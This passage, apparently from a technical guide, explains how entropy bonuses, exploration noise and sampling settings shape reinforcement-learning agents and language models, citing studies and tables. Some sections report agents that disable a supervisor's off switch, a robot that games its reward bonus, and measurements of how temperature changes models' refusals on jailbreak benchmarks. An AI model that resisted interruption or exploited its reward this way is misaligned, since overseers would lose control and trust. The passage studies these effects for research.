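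The failures resembled those in the toy problem. In one state, the vehicle was about to leave the track, and only a narrow range of steering and braking could bring it back. SAC's policy drove it further off course, toward states where many actions were about equally bad, so the entropy bonus was easy to collect. PPO's policy braked and steered back.

SAC and PPO differ in much more than entropy, so this comparison can't establish the cause by itself. A better test is the variant SAC-AdaEnt, which trains an extra value network on the same data but without entropy. Where the two networks' estimates for the available actions differ greatly, the policy update uses the network without entropy. The table gives mean returns, where higher is better, and standard deviations. Hopper is a standard task with a one-legged robot.

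| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, α tuned automatically | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The quadrotor result is fairly convincing. The vehicle result is in the same direction, but the spread between runs is nearly as large as the improvement. Automatic tuning, which applies one α to every state, improved the vehicle's results but worsened the quadrotor's.

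### What the bonus is good for

SAC beat PPO on the other three tasks in the same paper. In one, a wall stood between the agent and its goal. PPO got stuck in front of the wall, while the entropy bonus drew SAC's policy toward the ends of the wall and around it.

Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, explain part of this benefit. They used a five-by-five grid with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another, and computed every update exactly, which removed sampling error. About 25 percent of random starting points still led to the smaller reward without an entropy bonus, but none did with a bonus that shrank during training. The bonus smoothed the objective, which opened a path from the poor solution to the better one.

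They also trained simulated robots with different amounts of fixed noise and then tested them with the noise off. On Hopper and a two-legged walker, the noisier policies ended with 2 to 8 times the reward of the least noisy one. On HalfCheetah, the noise made little difference to the final result. Noise during training can thus produce a better policy even when noise is unwanted in deployment. An entropy bonus that fades away gives much of this benefit without leaving a permanent preference for entropy.

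Another defense of the bonus is that it prepares a policy for rewards that turn out to be wrong. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved that a policy trained with an entropy bonus is also optimal for an ordinary reward chosen by an adversary. The adversary tries to lower the agent's best achievable return but is penalized for departing from the original reward. Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine had earlier proved a similar result specifically for maximum-entropy learning. In their version, the adversary changes the reward for each action to r − α log π(a), which penalizes actions the policy takes often.

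In the toy problem, this penalty subtracts 1.61 from the reward for hitting the narrow target and adds 0.69 to the reward in the bad state, which gives exactly the soft values above. On this reading, the agent is sensibly hedging against an unreliable reward. But a team that trusts its reward, or worries about other kinds of error, gets the drawbacks of the hedge and little of the benefit.

### Removing entropy from the value estimates

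SAC uses entropy in two places. Its policy update favors spreading probability across actions, and its estimate of an action's value also includes the policy's entropy in later states. In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) removed entropy from only the value estimates and called the result SACLite.

In the toy problem at α = 1, SACLite's formula would remove the bias but not the noise. It would value the good state at about +1 and the bad state at −1, so the greedy policy would go to the good state, but the sampled policy would still go to the bad one about 12 percent of the time.

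Yu and colleagues show a related problem on a chain of five positions. Each step gives a reward of −0.05, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the far end. With α = 0.2, a policy that picks uniformly from its action range receives an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, so the agent gains about 0.09 on every step that doesn't end the episode. Standard SAC with α fixed at this value hardly ever learned to reach the end, but SACLite did.

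A two-legged robot showed the same incentive in a more realistic task. After about a million training steps, it began doing the splits on the ground, which let it avoid falling and collect the entropy bonus until the time limit. The algorithm was reducing α automatically, and the bonus had mostly decayed by 1.2 million steps, yet the robot was still doing the splits at 2 million. The training record should include the whole α schedule, because the cause can't be identified from the final value alone.

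Across a large set of control tasks, SACLite generally did as well as SAC or better. It did much better on two of four robot-arm tasks and on three of eight tasks from DeepMind's control suite, and about equally well on the suite's other five. On four standard locomotion tasks there was little difference. SACLite was also no less robust in a small test where an obstacle appeared only after training, averaging a return of 9.68 to SAC's 9.46. Much of what developers want from entropy seems to come from the policy update, so removing entropy from the value estimates is a simple first fix.

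### Entropy collapse in language models

Reinforcement learning on language models tends to reduce entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a feedback loop in which rewarding successful answers concentrates probability on them, so the model tries fewer alternatives, finds fewer new successes and becomes even less varied. Researchers call the end state *entropy collapse*.

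In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied entropy collapse in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained the model on about 17,000 mathematics problems with GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, and traced the collapse mainly to tokens in answers that scored above the average for their question. Less varied training problems and more updates on each batch of answers made it worse.

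Collapse also made the model overconfident. Before training, it gave correct answers clearly higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. A small positive entropy coefficient reduced the overconfidence, and a negative one, which rewards low entropy, increased it. A user may therefore keep seeing the same wrong answer because of training that rewarded other answers.

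Jin and colleagues also tested a bonus that switches on only when entropy falls below its level before training. The coefficient rises while entropy is too low and falls otherwise. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept improving and ended higher than without the bonus, so better performance doesn't require a loss of entropy.

### When the bonus reaches meaningless tokens

A fixed bonus is riskier. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with an entropy coefficient of 0.005. By step 40, the distribution for the first token of an answer was nearly uniform over the whole vocabulary, and the output was mostly meaningless. A coefficient of 0.001 didn't cause this, but it barely improved accuracy. The average over five mathematics benchmarks was 44.5 percent with an ordinary entropy bonus and 44.2 percent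 without one.

The size of the vocabulary helps explain the difficulty. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts about 10 actions in an Atari game with about 150,000 tokens in a language model, nearly all of them wrong at any given point. By the formula for π(a), holding one bad action to a probability of 1 percent requires a value gap of 4.6α, while holding 150,000 equally bad tokens to a combined 1 percent requires a gap of 16.5α.

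Longer outputs are more likely to contain an invalid token. If a fraction ε of the probability at each step goes to invalid tokens, the chance of writing T tokens without choosing one is (1 − ε)^T. With ε at one in 1,000, this is about 60 percent for 512 tokens but only 0.03 percent for 8,192. These figures underestimate the chance of a usable answer, because models can often recover from a stray token.

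Huang and colleagues tested how the effect of an entropy bonus changes with the token limit, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On competition mathematics, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy at a limit of 512 tokens, but every coefficient they tried reduced it at 4,096 tokens and above. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation reaching a target number, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered the score by 30.0 points at a limit of 32 tokens. At 512 tokens it lowered the score by 64.1 points, essentially all of the 64.12 percent the model scored without the bonus.

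Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. His upper bound on how far a policy falls short of the best one includes a term for the entropy bonus. With a single best answer, this term is λH log|A|, where λ is the coefficient, H here is the maximum length and |A| is the vocabulary size. Doubling the length doubles the term, while doubling the vocabulary adds comparatively little. The bound limits the possible loss but doesn't predict the actual loss. In an artificial task with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal but not when 5 or fewer were.

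Both papers propose limiting the bonus to plausible tokens. Huang and colleagues compute entropy only over the two most likely tokens, or over a top-p set with p at 0.99. Shen excludes the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary and adjusts the coefficient during training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 52.4 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems when trained with plain GRPO, 54.6 percent with an ordinary bonus and 55.2 percent with Shen's version.

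Shen's benchmark scores come from answers sampled at a temperature of 0.6, with top-k at 20 and top-p at 0.95. Those settings would hide any probability that the ordinary bonus had moved to tokens outside the top 20. A team that trains with a bonus and tests with truncation could miss damage to the tail of the distribution until an operator turns truncation off.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) is more favorable to the bonus. In its experiments, a coefficient of 0.005 prevented collapse better than 0.001 and gave better test results. The same value wrecked the model of Jiang and colleagues, so a coefficient that works in one training setup may not work in another. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), which studied training on few examples, again found that a simple bonus often led to incoherent text. Many language models were trained without a bonus, and Shen notes that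 the usual algorithms, including GRPO, leave it out. Anyone tracing a strange token should therefore first check whether the coefficient was above zero.

### Why average entropy is a poor test

Average entropy is easy to log, but it doesn't show which tokens hold the probability. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between two good words. Its entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If it instead gives 95.7 percent to one good word and spreads the other 4.3 percent evenly over 150,000 meaningless tokens, its entropy is still about 0.69, but sampling from this distribution without truncation would produce roughly 43 meaningless tokens in every 1,000.

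Entropy has also been a poor guide to performance in experiments. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one training method drove entropy close to zero early, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0 percent of a 500-problem mathematics test with greedy decoding. The best method reached 77.2 percent. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) describes runs in which rising entropy accompanied failure. Suppressing updates that would raise entropy made those runs more stable, and suppressing updates that would lower it made them fail sooner.

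A more direct measurement is the total probability the trained model gives to tokens outside a plausible set, such as the starting model's top-p set at 0.99 for the same preceding text. If that total rises with the bonus and stays flat in a matched run without it, the bonus is probably moving probability onto unlikely tokens. Some of those tokens may be good choices that training discovered, so someone should also read a sample of them.

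### Retraining with a smaller alpha

To test whether an entropy bonus caused a behavior, a team can retrain the model with a smaller α and everything else unchanged, then measure the behavior in both the sampled and the greedy policy. The toy problem shows why both measurements are necessary.

| α | Sampled policy goes to the bad state | Greedy policy goes to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | Bad state |
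| 0.8 | 45% | Good state |
| 0.5 | 16% | Good state |
| 0.2 | 0.05% | Good state |

When α drops from 1 to 0.8, the greedy policy goes from always wrong to always right, but the sampled policy barely improves and still goes wrong 45 percent of the time. Someone who tested only the sampled policy might conclude that α hardly mattered, while testing only the greedy policy might lead them to deploy the sampler thinking the problem was solved.

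If the behavior appears only in the sampled policy and becomes rarer as α falls, it is probably noise that the bonus preserved. If it also appears in the greedy policy and disappears at a smaller α, the bonus probably changed which action looked best. If changing α doesn't affect the behavior in either policy, the cause is more likely to be the reward, the training data or the software.

For a language model, the sampled test should use T = 1 without truncation, whatever the deployment settings are. The greedy test needs many prompts, because when two tokens are nearly tied, a single answer can change for reasons unrelated to the entropy bonus.

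Fine-tuning the existing model with a smaller α takes less compute than retraining but gives weaker evidence. The two-legged robot kept doing the splits long after its bonus had faded, so a behavior that persists through a short fine-tuning run may still have come from the bonus. Starting from a checkpoint saved before the behavior appeared avoids this problem. The team should also run several random seeds at each α, because the vehicle results varied so much.

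Using a smaller α from the start of training can also create a new problem, because the agent may explore too little and settle on a poor solution. If overall performance drops, the team can keep the original α early in training and lower it only toward the end. For an agent trained with SAC, the team can also add the extra value network used in SAC-AdaEnt and list the states where the estimates with and without entropy favor different actions. This takes one training run and shows which states to check first.

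## Deciding whether exploration noise stays on after training

An entropy bonus changes the weights. Exploration noise usually sits outside them, in the sampler, so an operator can switch it off. Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the two usual forms. *Epsilon-greedy* selection, for agents that choose from a list, takes the best-rated action except in a fraction ε of steps, when it picks one at random. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, the software adds *Gaussian noise*:

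a = μ(s) + σξ,

where μ(s) is the action the policy recommends in state s, ξ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the noise.

Gaussian noise makes small deviations common and large ones rare. Epsilon-greedy chooses its random actions uniformly, so a random pick is as likely to be a disastrous move as a harmless one. Even a small chance of a random pick at each step adds up over a long episode, as it does over a long answer from a language model. With ε at 0.01, about 63 percent of 100-step episodes contain at least one random pick. Some agents instead have noise inside the layers of the network, so setting ε to zero has no effect on them.

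Noise helps an agent in training because it reveals what untried actions lead to. Jaeger and Geiger point out that a trained agent normally stops learning, so it has nothing more to gain from trying them. That is a good reason to switch the noise off, unless the agent has learned to behave in a way that suits the noise. (For language models the corresponding setting is temperature, which the next section covers.)

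### Walking along a cliff

A problem from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook shows how noise can affect what an agent learns. *LEARN_CW_Script* (Weatherwax, 2007) reproduces it in code. The agent moves on a grid with four rows and twelve columns. It starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for every ordinary move. If it steps off the cliff, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. During learning, ε is 0.1.

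The textbook compares two algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total reward the agent will collect after taking action a in state s. Suppose the agent takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s'. The updates are

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s', b) − Q(s, a) ]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) ]

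where η is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 here. The maximum in Q-learning runs over every action b available in s'. In Sarsa, a' is the action the agent takes next, random or not.

Q-learning therefore values each state as if the best action will always follow, even though the agent sometimes picks at random. Sarsa's values account for the random picks. When one of them sends the agent over the cliff, the loss lowers the value of the move that brought it to the edge. Sarsa is called *on-policy* because it learns the value of the policy it follows, while Q-learning is called *off-policy*.

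Q-learning learns the shortest path, 13 moves along the edge. Eleven cells on that path border the cliff: the start and the ten directly above it. In each, one of the four moves leads over the edge, so the chance of falling is 0.1 × 1/4, or 2.5 percent. Ignoring detours, the chance of falling somewhere on the way is 1 − 0.975^11, or about 24 percent. Since the agent has to start again after each fall, an episode averages about 0.32 falls and loses about 32 points to them.

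Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid, which takes 17 moves if it follows the top row.

| | Edge path (Q-learning) | Upper path (Sarsa) |
|---|---|---|
| Return during learning, ε = 0.1 | About −50 | About −25 |
| Return with the noise off | −13 | −17 |

Switching off the noise reverses the ranking of the two paths. They perform equally well at an ε of roughly 1.5 percent, so halving the noise from its training level would still leave the edge path well behind. If ε shrinks gradually toward zero during training, both algorithms end up on the edge path.

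An agent trained with Q-learning and deployed with ε still at 0.1 would clearly show unselected behavior. Training included the penalty of 100 for stepping off the cliff, but Q-learning assigned it only to the random step itself, not to the path that made such a step dangerous.

### An agent that can raise its own noise

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test called "whisky and gold", in which the agent can change its own exploration noise. The agent crosses a grid to reach gold worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. On the way it can drink whisky worth 5 points, which raises its exploration rate to 0.9. Most of its later moves are then random, so it takes much longer to reach the gold.

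Rainbow, an improved version of DeepMind's deep Q-learning agent DQN, trained for a million steps. Its ε was fixed at 0.2 until it drank the whisky, which raised ε. With the usual Q-learning update, Rainbow drank the whisky and earned less, but with a Sarsa update it learned to walk around the flask. The test didn't apply to another agent, A2C, which explores by sampling from its own learned probabilities and so has no ε for the whisky to raise.

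The Q-learning update makes the same error here as on the cliff. It values the state after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold, so it treats the whisky as a net gain of 5 points. That estimate would be correct if an operator forced ε to zero in deployment, even after the agent drank.

A small change to the update can remove the error. Leike and colleagues limited Rainbow to one-step updates because, with three-step updates, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky. A three-step update adds up the rewards the agent received over three steps and estimates only the rewards after that, so it includes some of the effect of the noise. Someone investigating a Q-learning agent therefore needs to know how many steps its updates use as well as the algorithm's name.

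*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses the same environment with agents that receive a written description of the grid. The description calls the whisky an "item" worth 5 points but omits its effect on later moves, which the agents have to discover from experience.

### Which action enters the update

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to on-policy versus off-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed this explanation is incomplete. They trained four algorithms on a smaller version of whisky and gold. They also used another of the gridworlds, in which a supervisor may interrupt the agent unless it first disables its off switch.

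| Algorithm | Drinks the whisky? | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | No | Yes |

Both versions of Sarsa are on-policy. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action, a', from the policy as it was before the whisky or the supervisor interfered, and it ends up behaving like Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent actually carried out. Evolution strategies, which is also on-policy, tries variations of a whole policy and moves toward those with higher total reward, so its updates reflect the effects of any interference.

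An investigator therefore can't settle the matter from the label "on-policy" and has to check the training code to see which action the update uses. The same check applies when something else changes the action between choice and execution. Langlois and Everitt's examples include damaged motors and a policy compressed to fit on cheaper hardware.

Taking such changes into account during learning isn't always desirable. Both algorithms that avoided the whisky also disabled the off switch, because an interruption lowers reward just as random moves do. A developer who wants an agent to avoid self-inflicted noise but accept interruptions has to treat the two differently. Langlois and Everitt suggest logging the action the agent chose before the whisky randomized it. The randomness then becomes part of the environment's response, so Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky while still ignoring the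 off switch.

### Noise in Atari scores

Testers sometimes leave exploration noise on to make a test harder to cheat. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the original simulator for Atari games, long a standard test of reinforcement learning, was fully deterministic. Every game started in the same state, and the same moves always had the same results. An agent could therefore get a high score by memorizing a sequence of moves instead of learning to respond to the screen. When DeepMind tested DQN in 2015, it kept ε at 0.05, which disrupts any memorized sequence.

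A score from a test with ε set to 0.05 measures how the agent performs when 5 percent of its moves are random. Without those random moves, the agent might do better, or it might get stuck where a random move would have freed it, and the score isn't enough to tell which. The record of sampler settings should therefore list ε separately for training, testing and deployment.

Machado and colleagues recommend *sticky actions* instead. At each step, the simulator has a 0.25 probability of ignoring the agent's chosen action and repeating the previous one. This also defeats memorization, but the disturbance is part of the environment and is present during training too. Q-learning can account for it, for the same reason it can learn to avoid the whisky when the log records chosen actions. The agent's ε can then be zero during the test.

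### Training with noise and deploying the mean

In robotics and other continuous control, developers commonly train a noisy policy and then deploy only its mean action, μ(s). The practical reason, according to *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024), is that random controllers often fall short of the reliability, safety and traceability that vehicles and industrial plants need. The paper also works out how much performance can change when the noise is turned off.

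Let J_D(θ) be the expected return of a policy with weights θ and no noise. Let J_A(θ) be its expected return when every action receives independent noise with standard deviation σ. The main assumption is that a small change in the actions causes at most a proportionate change in return. If L is the constant of proportion, added up over all the steps of an episode, and d is the number of action dimensions (such as the joints of a robot), then

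|J_D(θ) − J_A(θ)| ≤ L √d σ.

Call the right-hand side B. Training with noise aims at the weights θ_A that maximize J_A, but the operator would prefer the weights θ_D that maximize J_D. These are related by

J_D(θ_D) ≤ J_A(θ_D) + B ≤ J_A(θ_A) + B ≤ J_D(θ_A) + 2B.

The first and last steps use the bound, and the middle step holds because no weights do better than θ_A with the noise on. The deployed policy therefore falls short of the best noise-free policy by at most 2B. Montenegro and colleagues also construct a problem where the shortfall is at least 0.28B, so a better proof could shrink the constant but couldn't remove the dependence on σ.

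The bound is useful only when L is fairly small. That may be true for a vehicle on a wide road, but near a sheer drop a tiny change in steering can turn a good run into a disaster, so L is very large and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

To bring the deployed policy within δ of the best one, they set

σ = δ / (6L√d),

which limits the effect of the noise to half of the permitted error. (The result assumes that any local optimum where training could get stuck is nearly as good as the best policy.) Such small noise makes learning slow. With σ fixed, their upper bound on the number of training episodes grows roughly as 1/δ³. When σ has to shrink along with δ, the bound grows as 1/δ⁵ if the task and policy are smooth, and as 1/δ⁷ if they are less so. Halving the permitted error then multiplies the bound by 32 or 128, instead of 8.

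Montenegro and colleagues say the formula shows that it is possible to learn a good noise-free policy this way, but that developers shouldn't take it as a practical recipe. Trying several noise levels is more realistic. In their experiments, they trained simulated robots with noise variances from 0.01 to 100 and compared the returns with noise on and off. The gap between the two returns widened as the noise grew, but the least noise didn't give the best deployed policy. When noise was added to the actions, the best variance was 1 for a swimming robot and 10 for Hopper and HalfCheetah. Too little noise can leave training stuck in a poor solution, which fits the results of Ahmed and colleagues described earlier.

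*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends this analysis to tasks with constraints. A developer who switches the noise off in such a task should recheck the constraints as well as the reward.

Deploying the mean also keeps any bias from an entropy bonus, as the previous section explained, and it can fail when a policy has two peaks. For example, if a policy steers around a post on either side, the average of the two directions leads straight into the post. In such cases the operator should deploy the more probable peak.

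### When removing the noise hurts

Leike and colleagues' "AI Safety Gridworlds" includes a room with two boxes, only one of which contains a reward. An opponent predicts the agent's choice from its past choices and puts the reward in the other box, so a predictable agent loses. The Rainbow agent learned to walk into a wall and stay there until epsilon-greedy noise pushed it left or right. This worked reasonably well while ε was high, but the training schedule lowered ε from 1 to 0.01. At 0.01, a random sideways move occurs only about once in 200 steps, and an episode lasts at most 100, so the same strategy performed poorly.

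A2C did almost as well as possible in the same room. It learned to choose between the boxes at random, with probabilities that are part of its policy and don't depend on ε. Always taking its most probable action would bring the problem back.

Randomness can also help when there is no opponent. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) trained DQN on a guessing game with pictures of clothing. The agent sees one picture and keeps guessing its category until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. The trained policy always gives the same answer to the same picture, so if its first guess about a new picture is wrong, it repeats that guess for the rest of the episode.

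Two variants did better on new pictures. One guesses at random after a first error, and the other works through the categories from most to least likely. With ten categories, the random guesser loses nine more points on average after the first error, while the agent that works through the list loses at most eight. All three agents performed equally well on the training pictures, so an operator could not have foreseen the repeated guesses from the training scores.

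The agent in this game has no memory of what it has already tried, and noise is a crude substitute. Noise can also make up for missing information about the current state. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) gives a small example in which the agent can't see which of three states it is in. The best policy that doesn't change over time picks the second of two actions with a probability of about 0.39, and it does better than always taking the same action.

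An operator can check for this problem by running the agent without noise in situations absent from training and counting the episodes in which it repeats the same few moves until time runs out. When Leike and colleagues changed the layout of one gridworld after training, some agents bumped into the same wall for a whole episode. Leaving some noise on may free such an agent, but random moves carry their own risks, so giving the agent a memory of its recent actions is often better.

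### Exploring on live users

Some systems keep learning after deployment. A news site that always features the article with the highest estimated click rate will never get the data to show that it has underrated another one. Many news sites use a *contextual bandit*, a program that makes one choice per visit, based on information about the visitor, and gets feedback only on that choice.

In 2009, for example, the software behind Yahoo's front page chose the featured article at random for a randomly selected group of visits, drawing from a pool that human editors had picked. Yahoo researchers described the experiment the following year, along with a way to limit exploration in regular use. The system uses a small share of the traffic for learning and shows everyone else the article with the best estimate so far.

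Random choices also let a team test a new policy on old records, provided that the log contains the probability of each choice. Suppose that on visit i the system showed article a_i with probability p_i and received reward r_i, such as 1 for a click. The estimated reward per visit of a new policy that always picks a particular article for a given visitor is

(1/n) Σ r_i / p_i, summing only over visits where the new policy would also have picked a_i,

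where n is the number of all logged visits. An article that the system had a 5 percent chance of showing counts 20 times, to stand in for the visits where it showed something else. This is importance sampling again, so it gives no estimate for articles that the old system never showed.

An operator can easily estimate in advance how many clicks exploration will lose. For example, a site with a million visits, ten articles and ε at 0.02 would show each article at random about 2,000 times. If the best article has a click rate of 5 percent and the average article 3 percent, the site would lose about 400 clicks.

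Showing someone a dull article at random does little harm, but other random actions could do a great deal. Leike and colleagues tested Rainbow and A2C in a gridworld where a robot must cross an island and is destroyed if it enters the water. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Epsilon-greedy exploration doesn't prevent such harm, because it picks at random from every available action. Yahoo's editors provided some protection by removing unsuitable articles before the random draw. For a system that recommends medical treatment or controls machinery, experts would have to restrict the choices much more tightly, and in many situations they should allow no random choice at all.

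### Choosing a setting

If the learning algorithm did not account for exploration noise, as in ordinary Q-learning, the operator should switch the noise off after training, because the learned values were calculated as if the agent would always take its best action. If some disturbance is unavoidable in deployment, such as a wheel that slips, the developer should include it in the training environment and log the actions that the agent chose, so that the agent can learn a path that leaves room for error.

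If learning took the noise into account, the operator should compare the policy with and without it, including in situations the agent didn't meet in training. If the policy does at least as well without the noise, the operator can turn it off. A policy like Sarsa's may still be needlessly cautious without the noise, but further training with a gradually decreasing ε lets it adapt. If the agent gets stuck or becomes easy to exploit without the noise, the operator should keep the noise at its tested level until the developer has given the agent a memory or trained it to randomize its own actions.

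If the operator needs the noise to collect data, it should affect only a limited share of traffic and choose only among actions acceptable for any user who might receive them. The log has to record the probability of every choice. The operator should decide beforehand how much data is enough and switch the noise off once it has that much, because random actions make the service worse if nobody learns from them.

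## Choosing decoding settings for a language model

An operator can switch off an agent's exploration noise, but a language model needs a sampler to write anything, and even greedy decoding is a sampler with its own failures. A sampler with too much randomness picks tokens that the model gave very low probability, while too little randomness may make the model repeat itself until it reaches its length limit. Operators therefore need to test their settings for both problems.

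### How one unlikely token changes an answer

Small risks at each step add up over a long answer. If a model gives 0.1 percent of its probability at each step to tokens that would be mistakes, a 1,000-token answer has about a 63 percent chance of containing at least one. To lower that chance to 1 percent, the model would have to give those tokens a total of only about 0.001 percent at each step.

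Temperature strongly affects this total when the probability is spread across many bad tokens. In the example below, the right token has a probability of 99.9 percent at T = 1, and 100 bad tokens have 0.001 percent each.

| T | Bad tokens combined, per step | At least one in 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0007% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 4.4% | Almost certain |

The sampler can't remove a token after choosing it. The model computes the next probabilities from all the text so far, including any mistake. In most of its training text, each sentence fits the ones before it, so the most likely continuation often treats the mistake as true. If the sampler picks 1981 instead of 1918 as someone's year of birth, the model may go on to put their school years in the 1990s, and every token after the date can have a high probability. The reader sees an ordinary factual error, and nothing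 in its style suggests that sampling caused it.

The opening words of a refusal are especially sensitive to decoding settings. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined how Qwen2.5-7B responds to harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. With greedy decoding, 87 of its 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". At T = 2, 43 percent of the answers to prompts it had refused greedily departed from the greedy wording within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening. Even so, about 93 percent of the answers ended up as coherent refusals, so the model often still refused after departing from its usual opening.

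### What truncation removes and distorts

Ari Holtzman and colleagues described both kinds of failure in 2019, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Searching for high-probability text gave bland, repetitive passages, while sampling from the whole distribution gave incoherent ones because it drew on what they called the unreliable tail. They proposed top-p sampling as a solution. In the example above, top-p at 0.95 and T = 1 leaves only the right token, which removes the 63 percent risk.

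However, truncation can remove continuations that the training text supported, as in the earlier example of a document beginning with "Donald". The training data doesn't explain why these continuations never appear, just as it doesn't explain a stray character. An operator who needs varied answers, for example to brainstorm names or write test cases, should check for missing answers as well as errors.

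Top-p also gives less protection at high temperatures if the software applies temperature first. At T = 2, the probability of the right token in the example falls to 76 percent. A top-p threshold of 0.9 then lets in 59 of the 100 bad tokens, and the sampler picks one of them about 16 percent of the time. Howard and colleagues saw a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B. With the default top-p of 0.9, their detector classed 70.5 percent of the model's answers as degenerate at T = 1.5 and 99.97 percent at T = 2. They had to switch it to p-less sampling, which sets the cutoff from the shape of the distribution. Their other six models combined top-p with top-k at 20 or 64. Top-k limits the number of bad tokens however flat the distribution becomes.

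### Refusals that change from run to run

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often sampling alone changes whether a model refuses. The experiment used 876 harmful prompts from the public BeaverTails dataset and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. Another language model labeled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts got more than one label across the 20 runs.

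The next table gives the share of prompts whose label changed between the five seeds at a single temperature.

| T | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Server rounding, described earlier, or inconsistent labels may explain the changes at T = 0, which can't come from random sampling. Most of the increase occurs between T = 0 and T = 0.7, a range that includes temperatures many operators would consider cautious.

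A prompt counts as changed in the headline figure even if 19 answers were refusals and one was a hedged partial answer. The share of changed prompts also rises with the number of runs, because a prompt that gets an unusual label 5 percent of the time has a 23 percent chance of showing it at least once in 5 runs and a 64 percent chance in 20. The share also depends on which model labels the answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 27.3 percent when Claude 3.5 Haiku did the labeling and 32 percent when Llama 3.1 70B did.

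How consistently the models answered depended heavily on the type of request. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. By that measure, 89 percent of the 112 requests involving copyrighted material were unstable, compared with 22 percent of the hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Much of the instability is therefore about whether to reproduce copyrighted text, and the models may never have learned a clear rule for that.

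Average compliance can hide inconsistent decisions. Llama 3.1 8B complied least often at T = 1, in 3.0 percent of its answers, but its decisions were also least consistent at that temperature. An operator who looked only at the average might have chosen the highest temperature as the safest. Larsen suspects that some high-temperature answers were too incoherent to count as compliance.

Larsen recommends testing each prompt at least three times, because a single answer matched the majority label only 92.4 percent of the time. Three answers are usually enough to find the majority label, but they can easily miss harmful answers that are in the minority. If a model complies with a request 5 percent of the time, all three samples will be refusals or partial answers in about 86 percent of tests.

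### How other settings affect safety

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, also refuse less reliably as randomness increases. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied temperature, top-p and top-k on two models trained with PreSafe, their method for teaching a model to decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model failed to refuse. The rate generally rose with each setting, most of all with temperature. On WildJailbreak, the harder of two benchmarks, it climbed sharply above T = 0.8. Because they tested only models with PreSafe training, the results can't show whether the training made the models more or less sensitive to temperature.

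Turning off the chain of thought also had a large effect. For a 7-billion-parameter model without PreSafe, it cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 79.6 to 24.8 percent. But it also cut the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50.0 to 19.3 percent, so few operators would accept it as a general fix. A settings sweep should still include the reasoning mode wherever users can change it.

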